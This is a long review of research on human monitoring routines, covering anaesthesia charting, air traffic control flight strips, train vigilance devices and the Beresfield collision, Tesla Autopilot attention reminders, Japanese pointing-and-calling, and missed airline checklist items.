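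The studies from the 1990s probably have the reverse problem. Automated records were still rare, and Johnstone (1997), in *Automated Anesthesia Records Not Given Fair Hearing*, put their cost at about $20,000 per operating room. Most of the anaesthetists in those studies had presumably learned on paper. People who have scanned the monitors every few minutes for years may keep doing so for a while after a machine takes over the chart. Noel's warning would then apply mainly to people who never acquired the habit. To test that, researchers would have to compare anaesthetists who trained on paper with anaesthetists who trained on automated records, after both groups had practised extensively with the method they used in the trial.

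### Writing and watching

Together, the five studies still provide some evidence against a large loss of attention, because they used different measures and at least one should have detected it. The few differences beyond the main results, such as the extra time Weinger's trainees spent watching the monitors, mostly favour having another person or a machine keep the record, but handwriting could still have a moderate benefit.

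In all five, the people who stopped writing still had to watch. An anaesthetist with an automated record remains responsible for the patient and has to adjust the drugs and respond when the blood pressure falls. The student pilots had less to do on their quiet flight, so a routine had more room to improve their attention. (AI systems that suggest a diagnosis take over part of the judgement as well as the writing, so these results don't carry over to them.)

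The studies also show little about whether comparison helps, because no group had to write down the blood pressure it expected five minutes later, read the actual value and explain the difference. The handwriting groups copied numbers onto a chart, which Bainbridge thought the least useful part of a routine. A fairer test would give everyone an automated record and have one group only watch, a second also copy the values, and a third predict each value before reading it. A slow bleed would be a good fault to detect, since blood pressure can stay near normal for some time while the heart rate gradually rises.

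As with fuel, a computer could do much of this comparison. Lerou and colleagues thought eight variables were too many to chart frequently by hand, and argued that an automated record would be more useful for spotting trends if the anaesthetist consulted it regularly. The anaesthetist would again have to remember to look at it. Edsall wanted the computer to display reminders, for example to check the patient's pressure points about once an hour, so the anaesthetist would still do the check but would not have to remember when it was due.

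### What anaesthesia staff think now

The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation endorsed automated record keeping in 2001, according to NYSORA's *Anesthesia and Health Information Technology*. *Manual Anesthesia Record Keeping at a Tertiary Care Center* (2021) reports that most hospitals in Nepal still use paper charts. The trial by Tse and colleagues appears to be the latest randomised comparison of the two methods, so more recent evidence consists of opinion and experience.

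Leonardsen, Bruun and Valeberg (2022), in *Anaesthesia personnels’ perspectives on digital anaesthesia information management systems*, interviewed nine anaesthetists and nine nurse anaesthetists at three Norwegian hospitals that had recently introduced such a system. Ten of the 18 believed the system made them less vigilant. They blamed the typing and the screens, especially at the beginning and end of an operation, and some said system errors also took their attention from the patient. Four said the system let them concentrate more on the patient. One of the four, a nurse who still used paper for major injuries, said writing down the values took almost all of one person's time in a large team.

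Noel feared that anaesthetists would have too little to do with the record, whereas the Norwegian staff complained that a supposedly automatic record gave them too much to do. Allard and colleagues had seen the same thing in 1995. The interviews are good evidence that the software was awkward to use, but weaker evidence about vigilance, because people judge their own attention badly, as Casner's pilots did. Managers also chose whom to invite to the interviews.

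Ten of the 18 thought the digital record was more trustworthy. An experienced anaesthetist admitted that in emergencies people used to "embellish" the paper chart by writing a higher blood pressure than the patient had. He was glad this was no longer possible.

Some specialists still recommend charting by hand, including Bischoff, Musk and colleagues (2026) in *Anaesthesia for pigs, sheep, goats and cattle involved in biomedical research*, their guidelines for a European federation of laboratory animal associations. They accept that it is slower but say it focuses attention on the value, the animal and the monitor, and they advise recording at least every five minutes. The working group says it relied on its members' experience where the research was weak. The human studies don't directly support the claim that handwriting focuses attention, but they don't refute it either. The advice may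 suit a laboratory where one person watches a sheep through a long, uneventful procedure, because the trials covered that situation least. Tse and colleagues warned that their findings might not apply to operations in which nothing goes wrong.

Hospitals that abandon paper records also lose a backup. The Norwegian system was often unavailable, and staff then had to return to handwritten charts, which the less experienced had never learned to use.

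## Paper flight strips in air traffic control

Air traffic control had a dispute similar to the one over handwritten charts. Controllers traditionally track each flight on a strip of paper. When the FAA planned to move this information onto screens, some researchers warned that controllers would lose track of their traffic.

The experiments gave little support to that warning. Controllers who couldn't write on their strips remembered the traffic about as well as those who could, and controllers with no strips at all still kept aircraft apart. But the experiments mostly tested people working alone, and in real control rooms two or three people often share the same strips.

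### What controllers do with a strip

A flight progress strip holds up to 31 items of information about one flight, such as its call sign, aircraft type, altitude and route. *Automation and Cognition in Air Traffic Control* (Vortac, Edwards and colleagues, 1994) describes how American controllers used strips for flights between airports. A computer prints the strip before the aircraft reaches the controller's sector, the block of airspace he is responsible for. He puts it in a plastic holder and stacks it in a rack beside the radar screen. When the aircraft enters the sector, he moves the strip to the active part of the rack and from then on writes changes of speed, altitude or route on it. Some of this writing is compulsory, because the strip is a legal record of the flight.

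Mackay's *Is Paper Safer?* reproduces the strip for an Air France flight from Bordeaux to Paris Orly. The strip gave an altitude of 31,000 feet and the times at which the aircraft should pass four beacons. The controller circled the code for Orly to show that he would hand the flight over to the airport's controllers. He wrote and underlined a new altitude of 25,000 feet and added an arrow as a reminder that the aircraft was descending. A "V" over the last beacon meant that the pilot could fly straight there and skip the two in between.

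Controllers slide or tilt a strip out of line to remind themselves that a flight needs attention, and put two strips side by side if the aircraft may come into conflict.

Controllers at the Paris centre that Mackay studied continually went through their aircraft one at a time, whether they had one or two dozen, looking first at the radar and then at the strip. This is very close to an active monitoring routine, except that it has no fixed interval. The strip gives the expected altitude and times, and the radar shows where the aircraft actually is. Unlike someone filling in an anaesthetic chart, the controller mostly records his own decisions instead of copying readings, which should be the kind of writing most likely to help memory, if any does.

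### Hopkin's argument

In the late 1980s, V. D. Hopkin, a British human factors specialist, argued that controllers need to handle their strips to maintain their mental picture of the traffic. Automatic updating would remove the work of writing on strips and putting them in order. *Reduced Posting and Marking of Flight Progress Strips* (Truitt, Durso and colleagues, 2000) summarizes Hopkin's view that controllers who no longer did this work would remember less, have weaker situation awareness and perform worse.

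Memory research offers some support. In Slamecka and Graf's 1978 experiments, people remembered words they had produced themselves better than words they had only read. Hopkin similarly wrote that because a controller chose to move a strip out of line as a reminder, the action "helped the controller recall why it had been taken". Controllers seem to agree that strips help. Among 170 controllers interviewed across the United States, the three most used memory aids were arranging strips, offsetting them and writing on them.

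A paper strip can help a controller in three ways, and replacing it with a computer would affect each differently. Handling the strip may draw his attention to the flight, so that he remembers it better. The strip also serves as external memory, since he can look up an altitude he has forgotten. And it lets colleagues see what he has done or plans to do. Hopkin's warning is mainly about attention, because a screen can also store an altitude and show it to colleagues.

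### Strips that controllers could not touch

O. U. Vortac is a joint pen name for three psychologists at the University of Oklahoma. With colleagues there and at the FAA's Civil Aeromedical Institute, they tested a more extreme change than the FAA was planning. Their 20 participants were FAA Academy instructors and fully qualified controllers. Ten used ordinary strips. The other ten had strips showing only the call sign, aircraft type, altitude and route. They could not write on these strips, and they could not move them because the researchers had glued the holders together. Both groups could look up full flight plans on the computer.

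Each instructor worked alone through two half-hour simulations with about 28 flights in each. An expert assessed how well they controlled the traffic in the first simulation and found no significant difference between the groups.

The second simulation tested attention and memory. The researchers telephoned seven times, as neighbouring control centres often do, and timed the answers. Three pilots made requests before they reached the sector, so the controller had to remember to deal with the requests later. After 16 minutes the researchers used a freeze probe, in which the controller marked the aircraft on a map and recalled details of the flights.

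| Measure | Ordinary strips | Restricted strips | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft placed on the map with the right call sign | 30% | 44% | No |
| Entry altitudes recalled, for aircraft on the radar | 23% | 25% | No |
| Time to answer the telephone | 23.1 seconds | 27.7 seconds | No |
| Time to search the rack, per strip | 0.60 seconds | 0.62 seconds | No |
| Turns the controller had planned, as a share of those made | 52% | 80% | Yes |

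The instructors with ordinary strips made about 127 marks in half an hour, or four a minute, but remembered no more than the others. Altitude at entry is not an ideal test, because the computer had already printed it. With only ten people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a moderate difference. But the small differences in recall favoured the group that could not write.

The controllers who didn't have to maintain the strips also remembered to grant more of the pilots' delayed requests (p ≈ .03). Vortac and colleagues suggested that not having this task freed them to think further ahead. Less work alone didn't seem to explain the improvement, since they were no quicker to answer the telephone. The result is encouraging, but it comes from three requests per controller in an experiment with many measures.

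The planning result is harder to interpret. During the pause, controllers drew the paths they expected aircraft to take over the next ten minutes. Those with ordinary strips later made 14 turns they had planned and 13 they had not, while the restricted group made 16 planned turns and four unplanned ones. An unplanned turn may show poor planning, but it may also be a prompt correction. In the first simulation, the restricted group had finished with about one more route change per controller still to make than the group with ordinary strips. They may therefore have been slower to reroute aircraft, a possibility that Vortac and colleagues took seriously.

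### No strips at all

In *How Controllers Compensate for the Lack of Flight Progress Strips*, Albright, Truitt and colleagues (1996) tested 20 working controllers in Atlanta on a simulation of a busy high-altitude sector. Each controller handled 22 or 23 flights in one 25-minute session with strips and a similar number in another with only a notepad. The researchers varied the order of the sessions and recorded what the controllers did, how an expert rated them and how much workload they reported.

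Without strips, controllers called up flight plans on the computer 22.4 times on average, compared with 5.8 with strips. They wrote very little on the notepad. They watched the radar for 19 of the 25 minutes, up from 14 with strips, but several misjudged their own attention and thought they had been able to watch it less.

Neither the expert's ratings nor the controllers' workload ratings differed significantly between working with and without strips. At the end of a session, controllers had an average of 17.0 actions left to complete without strips and 18.9 with them. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the published test, runs from about five and a half fewer actions without strips to about two more. A large loss of efficiency from removing the strips is therefore unlikely.

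A controller with no strip rack has little to look at besides the radar, so more time watching it isn't necessarily better monitoring. Albright and colleagues did not test memory, so their experiment can't show whether the extra time gave controllers a better picture of the traffic.

Without strips, controllers took 35 seconds to grant pilots' requests instead of 24. The size of this delay is uncertain, because the confidence interval runs from about half a second to 21 seconds and the researchers compared ten behaviours in all. The result also seems to contradict the earlier experiment, in which controllers who could not write on their strips granted more requests. But those controllers had to remember a request until the aircraft arrived, and they could still read the route and altitude from the strip. The Atlanta controllers could often respond without waiting, but they had to find the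 flight plan first. The two results suggest that a strip is useful mainly for looking things up. Albright and colleagues therefore raised the possibility of keeping strips but no longer requiring controllers to write on them.

### Making the writing optional

Truitt and colleagues tested a similar procedure with 48 controllers in Cleveland and Jacksonville, 16 working alone and 32 in pairs. Once they had established radar and radio contact with an aircraft, they could usually remove its strip, and they no longer had to write down anything recorded elsewhere. Controllers working alone in low-altitude sectors kept an average of 10.6 strips in the rack instead of 14.5.

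The researchers found no harm to performance, communication within the pairs or handover briefings. Most participants preferred the new procedure. But everyone used the normal procedure first, so practice could have hidden a small loss. The change was also mild, since controllers working alone in the low-altitude sectors still made 4.2 marks per strip, down from 4.8.

In an earlier experiment, aviation students remembered more of their past instructions when they wrote on strips, which seemed to support Hopkin. But the session with writing always came second, as Truitt and colleagues point out. Zingale, Gromelski and colleagues then tested eight real controllers in *Influence of Individual Experience and Flight Strips on Air Traffic Controller Memory* (1993), using freeze probes to ask where each aircraft was and what instruction it had last received. Writing made no significant difference,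 though a study of eight people could detect only a very large one.

All the controllers in these experiments were experienced, and they worked for half an hour or less at a time with researchers watching. Like the anaesthetists who had learned on paper charts, they may have kept habits that newcomers would never form. The simulations were also fairly busy, and nobody tested the quiet periods that most worried some Paris controllers. They told Mackay that a tool that removed the routine of checking each aircraft would make it easier to stop paying attention at those times.

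### Strips in a shared control room

Mackay spent four months with a team of controllers near Paris and took detailed notes on more than 100 hours of work. Usually one controller talked to the pilots and watched the radar while another organized the incoming traffic.

The second controller could show how urgent a problem was by where she put the strip. She kept it out of her colleague's view if the problem could wait, moved it to the edge of his view if he needed to act soon, and put it right in front of him if the problem was urgent. He could see the strip without breaking off a conversation with a pilot. When a team divided its sectors between two desks, the person who picked up a strip took responsibility for the aircraft. Two controllers sometimes wrote on different strips at once, and each would later check what the other had written.

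AVweb's *Say Again? #42*, a column about the second controller's job at Atlanta, describes using strips to spot conflicts before they appear on the radar and to coordinate with other sectors. Albright's experiment took place at the same centre, but each controller worked alone, which four of them called unusual. The experiment therefore couldn't show what a team would lose without strips.

Controllers in airport towers make notes for different reasons depending on their job. Durso, Dattel and colleagues studied ten American towers in *Real-Time Use of Paper in Air Traffic Control Towers* (2008). Controllers who issued flight clearances tended to make notes to reduce their workload or help communication. Those who handled take-offs and landings did so more to help their memory and situation awareness.

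Mackay's observations also show a weakness in using writing to direct attention. Controllers in Paris wrote more in moderate traffic and kept notes to a minimum under stress, though they still ran their hands over the strips. Anaesthetists similarly leave gaps in the chart at the busiest moments. Some senior controllers wrote very little at any time and filled in the strips just before the next team arrived. Those late notes could help the next team, but they would not have directed the writer's attention earlier in the shift.

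Field studies like this one are good evidence of how teams use strips, but they can't show that teams would make more mistakes without them. Mackay inferred many of the safety benefits from what she saw, and favoured keeping paper strips and connecting them to a computer. Paper also has risks. One student, too busy to deal with a strip, put it in his pocket and then couldn't remember where it was.

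### Electronic strips

When a controller enters an altitude in a computer instead of writing it by hand, the computer can use it to predict conflicts and show it to people in other rooms. Electronic strips can therefore improve on paper as external memory. Their design determines whether they also help the controller's attention and the team.

Mackay visited a centre at Maastricht that had replaced paper strips with electronic ones in its simplest sectors. In two days she saw only one person use the electronic strips, a student taking his qualification test. The controllers said the strips were useless because they arranged themselves automatically. Everyone made handwritten notes on a pad of paper. One controller said she didn't always reread her notes, but that writing them helped her remember what she had decided.

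Her account is close to Hopkin's argument, but it is one person's impression, and the experiments found no such benefit. The pads may simply have replaced a reminder that the electronic strips no longer provided. Traffic was light enough for controllers to manage without the strips, since aircraft stayed in a Maastricht sector for only two to five minutes, compared with 25 or more in Paris.

Managers do not always know how much their staff still use paper. At Amsterdam's approach centre, Mackay's host told her that controllers no longer wrote on strips. He let her take about 50 used strips, and 80% had writing on them.

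A more recent survey, *Initial Effect of Electronic Flight Strips on Air Traffic Controllers’ Performance*, reported that electronic strips were easier to write on and pass to colleagues, and that the control room was quieter. It also reported weaker situation awareness, less teamwork and inconsistent arrangement of the strips. The complaint about awareness is weak evidence because the survey did not test what controllers knew. The complaint about teamwork deserves more weight because it fits what Mackay saw in Paris, and most of the experiments could not have detected a loss of teamwork.

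Controllers took one to two weeks on average to adapt. The half-hour experiments therefore tested people who had barely begun to adapt, and some of the measured delays might have disappeared with practice.

Paper also remains useful as a backup. Ron Longley, a manager at Britain's air traffic control service, told FlightGlobal that a paper strip can't crash when the display does. When the printers break down, controllers in Paris write the strips by hand.

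## Attention prompts and spoken checks for train and car drivers

Air traffic controllers who check their aircraft one by one do so on their own initiative, but many trains and some cars prompt the driver at intervals and brake if the driver doesn't respond. The driver responds by pressing a button or nudging the steering wheel, which is possible without knowing whether the signal ahead is red. Japanese train drivers also have a more demanding routine, in which they point at the signal and say aloud what it shows.

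A prompt can show that the driver is conscious, but people learn to answer it with very little attention. Pointing and calling requires the driver to read something first, and it reduced errors in the laboratory. However, the laboratory task was a short exercise in pressing the right button, so the result may not apply to a train driver who supervises a railway line for hours.

### How a vigilance device works

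Many locomotives have a vigilance device that stops the train if the driver becomes incapacitated. New South Wales Department of Transport's *Coal Train Collision, Beresfield NSW*, an inquiry report on a 1997 accident, describes the version on Australian coal trains:

1. A timer starts when the brakes come off, and starts again whenever somebody presses a reset button.
2. After 60 seconds without a press, a light flashes on the driver's console.
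3. If nobody presses the button in the next 17 seconds, a bell rings as well.
4. After another 17 seconds, the device applies all the train's brakes.

If a driver collapses just after pressing the button, the brakes come on 94 seconds later. At 63 km/h, the train travels more than 1.6 kilometres in that time. In *System Analysis on Driver Monitoring System for Mainline Railway*, Mok (2024) reports that British passenger trains allow 60 seconds plus five to respond, and considers even that far too long.

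### The Beresfield collision

On 23 October 1997, a loaded coal train ran into the back of another that was waiting at a red signal near Beresfield station. The driver and his assistant, called the observer, jumped out just before the impact and were seriously injured, as was a person on the platform. The locomotive's data logger recorded the last two minutes.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:30:15 | Train passes a yellow caution signal at 45 km/h |
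| 06:30:54 | Somebody presses the reset button |
| 06:31:20 | Somebody presses it again |
| 06:31:46 | Train passes a red signal at 63 km/h |
| 06:32:02 | Driver applies the emergency brakes |
| 06:32:25 | Collision at 50 km/h |

The logger did not record the signal colours, so the investigators inferred them from the position of the stationary train. Tests found no fault in the signalling.

The second press came 26 seconds after the first and 34 seconds before the warning light was due, so it was presumably made out of habit. It also restarted the timer, so the brakes would not have come on until 06:32:54. If the driver had fallen unconscious immediately after it, the device would have stopped the train about half a minute too late.

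The crew could still have avoided the collision by braking at the red signal. The stationary train was 678 metres beyond it, and the predicted stopping distance was 579 metres. The driver braked 308 metres after the signal, apparently when he saw the other train.

The investigators thought the driver had probably been in automatic behaviour, a state in which a very tired person can still do simple, familiar tasks but can't respond quickly to anything critical. He and the observer had been working afternoon and night shifts, and a computer model put their fatigue slightly above the recommended limit. He had waved back to the driver of a passing train shortly before, so he was probably not asleep. Neither man could remember the signals, and the diagnosis is based mainly on their roster and the logger. Perhaps the driver was awake enough but had stopped looking closely after a long run of green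 signals. Either way, he could operate the device without knowing what the signals showed.

*The effectiveness of driver vigilance control systems on locomotives* (Haworth, Regan and Larsson, 2000) reviewed the device after the accident and concluded that a driver can operate it largely without thinking. People do much the same when they click through a software agent's approval prompt without reading it.

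### Changing the prompt

More frequent prompts would detect an unconscious driver sooner, but they can distract a conscious one. *Concern regarding a vigilance timing cycle*, published by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, records a confidential complaint that prompts came as often as every 25 seconds on long-haul trips. According to the complaint, drivers had to look away from the track to check that the flashing light was the vigilance light and not another message on their displays. This is one person's concern, not a finding, but the car study below measured a similar effect.

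On the trains in that complaint, other actions also reset the timer, such as sounding the horn or switching on the wipers. This spares a busy driver some prompts, but the check can fail if a machine performs the action. ISHN's *NTSB to railroad industry automated systems can't replace humans* describes an accident involving an American train whose horn repeatedly sounded the pattern for level crossings after one push of a pedal. Each blast reset the alertness device as if the driver had sounded the horn by hand, so the device could neither warn the crew nor apply the brakes. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) issued urgent recommendations before it had established the accident's cause.

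The Beresfield investigators suggested that a better device would require one of several responses, chosen at random. The driver would find it harder to respond by habit, but could still respond correctly without looking at the track. They thought a more effective device would recognise caution and stop signals and brake unless the driver explicitly acknowledged them. The prompt would then come when the signal required him to act. He might still learn to cancel it by habit on a line where he met caution signals all day.

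Automatic braking at a red signal doesn't depend on the driver's attention, and parts of Sydney's passenger network already had it. Haworth and colleagues assumed it was not feasible across the whole state, so they recommended improving the vigilance device instead. They expected this to reduce the risk of a similar accident but not eliminate it.

### Attention reminders in cars

Some cars can steer within a lane and keep their distance from the car in front, but the driver has to keep watching the road. The car shows a reminder if it detects that the driver may have stopped watching. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) examines how people respond to these reminders over time. The researchers came from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American non-profit organisation, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

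In one study, 14 drivers, 12 of them men, drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. None had used automation like Tesla's Autopilot before. They covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 attention reminders, about one every three miles.

The car monitored attention by measuring the force on the steering wheel. When it detected too little force, the display showed a message and a flashing blue light. If the driver didn't respond, the car added one tone, then two, and finally a continuous sound while it slowed down and disabled Autopilot for the rest of the trip. The driver could stop the sequence by nudging the wheel or turning a small control on it. Only 72 of the reminders went beyond the silent first stage, and 16 ended with Autopilot disabled.

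| Measure | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage reminders per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated reminders per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Times the car disabled Autopilot | 9 | 1 |
| Hand already on the wheel when the reminder began | 80% | 43% |
| Time to put a hand back on the wheel | 2.77 seconds | 2.81 seconds |

Drivers learned to avoid the penalty, but they also triggered more reminders. In the recorded periods around first-stage reminders, the share of time drivers had no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first and fourth weeks. Time spent on other activities rose by nine points, as did glances away from both the road and the display. Mueller and colleagues concluded that drivers had learned how long they could do something else before the warnings escalated.

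The researchers recorded behaviour only from ten seconds before each reminder to ten seconds after it, so part of this change could be misleading. In the first week, many drivers were holding the wheel too lightly for the sensor to detect. If they learned to hold it more firmly, those reminders would disappear, and a larger share of the remaining ones would involve drivers with their hands off the wheel. But this can't explain the whole change, because multiplying the figures in the table suggests that reminders that began with both hands off the wheel rose from roughly 50 to 190 per 1,000 miles.

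Drivers with their hands off the wheel took as long to put one back after a reminder in week 4 as in week 1, so by that measure they had not become more alert. However, in week 4 they took their hands off again about a second sooner once the reminder ended. In 126 cases, drivers nudged the wheel with a knee or another part of the body instead of a hand.

The reminder also drew drivers' eyes away from the road. They were looking at the road 77% of the time before a first-stage reminder and 56% of the time during it. Most of the difference was time spent looking at the central display, which they had to read to get the message.

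The study had only 14 participants, and one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 times the car disabled Autopilot. The fall from nine to one may therefore largely reflect how that driver learned. The study also can't show whether the reminders made driving safer overall, because no group used Autopilot without them and the researchers didn't measure what drivers did between reminders.

A second month-long study, of Volvo's Pilot Assist, found that drivers were much more likely to use their phones or eat with the system on than when driving unassisted. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that one of the three groups of drivers was distracted more than 30% of the time with it on. The groups had different versions of the software, but the researchers couldn't say whether that explained the differences between them.

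### Watching the driver's eyes

A camera that tracks the driver's eyes or head should be better at detecting inattention than a sensor in the wheel. It could detect a driver reading a phone while steadying the wheel with a knee. It might also prompt attentive drivers less often. In about half of the first-stage reminders on Autopilot, the driver already had a hand on the wheel, and drivers were looking at the road most of the time just before a reminder began.

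The Tesla had a camera facing the driver, but Autopilot did not use it to monitor attention at the time, so the study can't show whether people would learn to work around a camera as they did around the wheel sensor. Drivers might learn how long they can look away, or they might look up at regular intervals without taking much in. Mueller and colleagues suggest that cars start their reminders earlier, escalate them faster and adapt to drivers who keep losing attention, but they had not tested these changes.

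Cameras can also fail to capture a driver's eyes. When the researchers analysed their own video, they could not tell where drivers were looking in about a third of first-stage reminders, often because of darkness or sunglasses. A purpose-built eye tracker may do better. But the researchers point out that no system on the market can determine what a driver is thinking about, and a daydreaming driver may be looking straight ahead.

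Drivers may also object to being watched. In 2016 a tram in Croydon, south London, took a 20 km/h bend at 73 km/h and derailed, killing seven people. Investigators thought the driver had probably lost awareness, perhaps in a brief involuntary sleep. They recommended that the operator look into technology to monitor drivers' alertness and to brake automatically if a tram was going too fast. When the operator put a monitoring device in the cabs, the drivers' union called strikes on two days, according to Rail Engineer's *Microsleep causes accidents*. Automatic braking would slow a speeding tram whether or not the driver was paying attention.

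### Pointing and calling

Japanese steam locomotive crews began calling signals to each other in the early twentieth century and added pointing some decades later. Many other industries have since adopted the practice. Mitobe and Higuchi (2016), for example, write that healthcare workers customarily point at drugs and prescriptions.

A guide from Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare describes the full movement. The worker looks at the object, stretches out the right arm, points with the index finger and says what is being checked. He then raises the hand to his ear and pauses to consider whether everything is as it should be. If it is, he swings the hand down towards the object and says "Yoshi!" ("good"). The guide is for care homes and similar places, and suggests touching the object silently where shouting would disturb residents.

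A train driver who uses pointing and calling points at a signal and says its state aloud. This covers the first two steps of an active monitoring routine, reading a value and saying it aloud, and the pause gives him time for the comparison. Like the pilots who pointed out lakes from the air, he has to find the object before he can point at it. He checks a signal when the train reaches it rather than at a fixed interval.

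The Beresfield crew had no such rule. The observer said he called signals only sometimes, while the driver said the observer normally called the caution and stop signals. Calling every signal might have made one of the men look properly at the yellow signal. It would also have given each man a chance to notice that the other had said nothing or called the wrong colour.

### The 1994 experiment

The figures that people usually cite for pointing and calling come from a 1994 experiment by Japan's Railway Technical Research Institute. The ministry's guide gives the share of button presses that were wrong:

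| What the person did | Wrong presses |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 2.38% |
| Called only | 1.0% |
| Pointed only | 0.75% |
| Pointed and called | 0.38% |

Doing both reduced errors by 84%. Calling alone left 42% of the errors and pointing alone left 32%. If the two worked independently, doing both should leave 42% of 32%, which gives an error rate of

2.38% × 0.42 × 0.32 = 0.32%

The observed rate is close to this, so pointing and calling may help in different ways. But the chart doesn't give the number of presses. With 1,000 presses in each condition, pointing alone would have produced about eight errors and the combination about four, a difference that could easily be chance. The contrast with the 24 errors made by people who neither pointed nor called would be much more convincing.

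*Laboratory experiment for verifying the effectiveness of “finger-pointing and call”* (Haga, Akatsuka and Shiroto, 1996) appears to be the full report of the same experiment. Researchers had already tested the method on a complex choice task in 1965.

In these choice tasks, the right answer keeps changing, so the participant has to look each time. A train driver, though, may pass green signals for hours and could learn to point and call "green" before really looking. An error rate from a short session of button presses doesn't show how often that happens.

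### Why it might work

*Effect of finger pointing on eye movement* (Haga, 2007) lists four proposed explanations for why pointing and speaking may reduce errors: pointing directs attention to the object; using the eyes, ears, mouth and muscles makes the check more reliable; speaking and moving keep people alert; and the procedure prevents hasty responses. The earlier experiment, which measured response times, gave some support to the fourth explanation, that people make fewer errors because they are forced to slow down. A control group that waited equally long without pointing or speaking would be a good test of this explanation.

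Haga tested whether pointing directs the eyes. Twenty students watched a screen on which a triangle or square appeared briefly to the left or right, and then another appeared in the centre. They clicked a mouse if the two shapes matched. None of the students spoke, but half of them pointed at every shape.

The students who pointed looked directly at the first shape in 95.7% of the trials, compared with 75.2% for the others. They also looked at it longer. Accuracy was almost the same, at 97% and 98%, but Haga had deliberately made the task easy enough to do without looking closely.

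In the last trial, the first shape was a triangle with a gap at the top. Haga expected pointing to help students notice the gap, but only three of the ten who pointed did, compared with two of the ten who had not pointed. With groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit. Still, most of those who pointed did not notice the gap, even though pointing had made them more likely to look at the shape. Similarly, a camera that tracks a driver's eyes can detect where he looks but not what he notices.

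Shigemori, Sato and colleagues (2013), in *Human error prevention effect of point and call check*, ran five experiments on five possible functions of pointing and calling, including moving the eyes to the object faster and strengthening memory, and reported support for all five. Kajita (2017), in the undergraduate thesis *タイムプレッシャーが指差呼称の効果と行動変容に及ぼす影響*, found no benefit for memory, but people who pointed and called while matching items under time pressure made fewer errors. The task partly involved searching for items, which pointing may have made easier, so the result may not apply to checking something when the person already knows where it is.

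When the check is made may matter too. Takahashi and Haga, in *指差呼称が記憶成績に及ぼす効果*, describe three points at which workers in industrial plants use pointing and calling: when they read an instruction, when they look at the equipment, and after they have operated it. Earlier experiments could explain a benefit at the equipment or afterwards, but not when reading the instruction, because the worker then has to remember it. Reading an instruction is closer to supervision, in which an operator needs to remember one reading until the next.

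### Pointing and calling at work

New York's subway adopted part of the method in 1996. Before opening the doors, the conductor points at a striped board on the platform, which is opposite his window only if the train has stopped in the right place. Flight Safety Australia's *Point it, call it, get it right* reports the transit authority's claim that the number of trains stopping in the wrong place fell by 57% within two years. That is encouraging because these were real faults, but pointing may not have caused the fall. The authority introduced the rule after a series of incidents in which doors opened in tunnels, and incident numbers tend to fall after an unusually bad period anyway. There was also no comparison group of conductors who did not point.

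Workers may also not follow a rule to point and call. In *建設現場における「指差呼称」の実態把握と定着手法の思索について*, a master's thesis on the Japanese construction industry, Hamaguchi (2021) notes that the industry had adopted the method without collecting data on whether workers used it. Hamaguchi watched a building site in Osaka from 9:30 a.m. to 3 p.m., except during the lunch break, and saw no one point and call during the 70 tasks that required it.

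## Missed checks in cockpits and falsified rounds in nuclear plants

Airline pilots do most of the checks their manuals require, but they miss some, do others late and recite others without looking. They seldom correct these lapses. In nuclear plants, some operators have logged readings from rooms they never entered.

Safety bodies have published sensible advice on preventing missed checks. This advice is based mostly on experience, incident reports and observation, and there is little experimental evidence that crews who follow it catch more faults.

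### Sixty airline flights

Dismukes and Berman (2010), in *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, studied 60 ordinary flights at three airlines. Berman, an airline pilot, sat in the cockpit's spare seat and noted every departure from written procedures that he could see, however small. He counted 899, an average of 15 per flight, with a range of one to 38. Of these, 194 involved checklists, 391 monitoring, and 314 the basic work of flying, navigating and setting up the aircraft.

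He called them deviations instead of errors because some were reasonable. A pilot listening to air traffic control, for example, may be right to make a routine call a few seconds late.

Somebody corrected only 18% of the deviations. The rate depended heavily on the type:

| Deviation | Times observed | Times corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Callout late or missing | 211 | 12 |
| Required verification missing | 113 | 1 |
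| Aircraft's state or position not monitored | 67 | 9 |
| Checklist read without first going through the panel | 48 | 1 |
| Aircraft system set up wrongly | 62 | 32 |
| Autopilot panel set wrongly | 18 | 14 |
| Poor coordination with air traffic control | 33 | 25 |

Crews corrected about half or more of the deviations in the last three rows, which tend to have visible results. A missed check usually has no visible result, and once the moment for a callout has passed, there is often nothing left to correct.

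About 140 of the 211 late or missing callouts were the one a pilot must make when the aircraft is 1,000 feet from the altitude where it should level off. A chime sounds at about the same moment, and Berman counted the call as late if the pilot made it only after the chime. He estimated that crews missed the call about a third of the time.

A callout prompted by the chime still reminds both pilots to watch the aircraft level off. But if somebody has set the automation wrongly, the chime may not sound, and a pilot who has learned to wait for it will not make the callout when the crew needs it.

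At these airlines, pilots usually go through the switches in a set order and then read a shorter checklist to confirm the most important ones. In 48 cases they skipped the first pass and used the checklist as a list of things to do, so they could miss anything that wasn't on it. In 43 cases a pilot answered without looking, answered before looking, or said an item was correct when it was not. One captain answered "On" for an air supply that was off. Crews also left out or shortened items 42 times and ran the checklist from memory 17 times.

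Dismukes and Berman suggest that a pilot who answers without looking may be remembering setting the switch a minute earlier or on a previous flight. A pilot may also look at a switch and see it in its usual position, even when it isn't, because it has been there hundreds of times. Dismukes and Berman describe these explanations as somewhat speculative, and they did not interview the crews.

The crews performed nearly all of the thousands of small steps correctly. One airline's checklists had 197 challenges and responses, and crews averaged 3.2 checklist deviations per flight. Since each item can go wrong in several ways, Dismukes and Berman put the error rate well below 1% per opportunity. That average is reassuring about pilots in general, but it doesn't show that crews missed one callout a third of the time.

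The counts come from one observer, who judged where pilots were looking from the direction of their heads. He was sometimes taking notes when the crew was busiest. The pilots knew he was there, so they may have been more careful than usual. Pilots may also have noticed deviations that nobody corrected. In simulator research that Dismukes and Berman cite, the most common reason pilots gave for not challenging an error was that they had seen it and thought it too minor to mention.

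The study examined the consequences of 518 deviations on 31 of the flights. About 89% had no visible effect, but 44 put the aircraft in a state the crew then had to correct.

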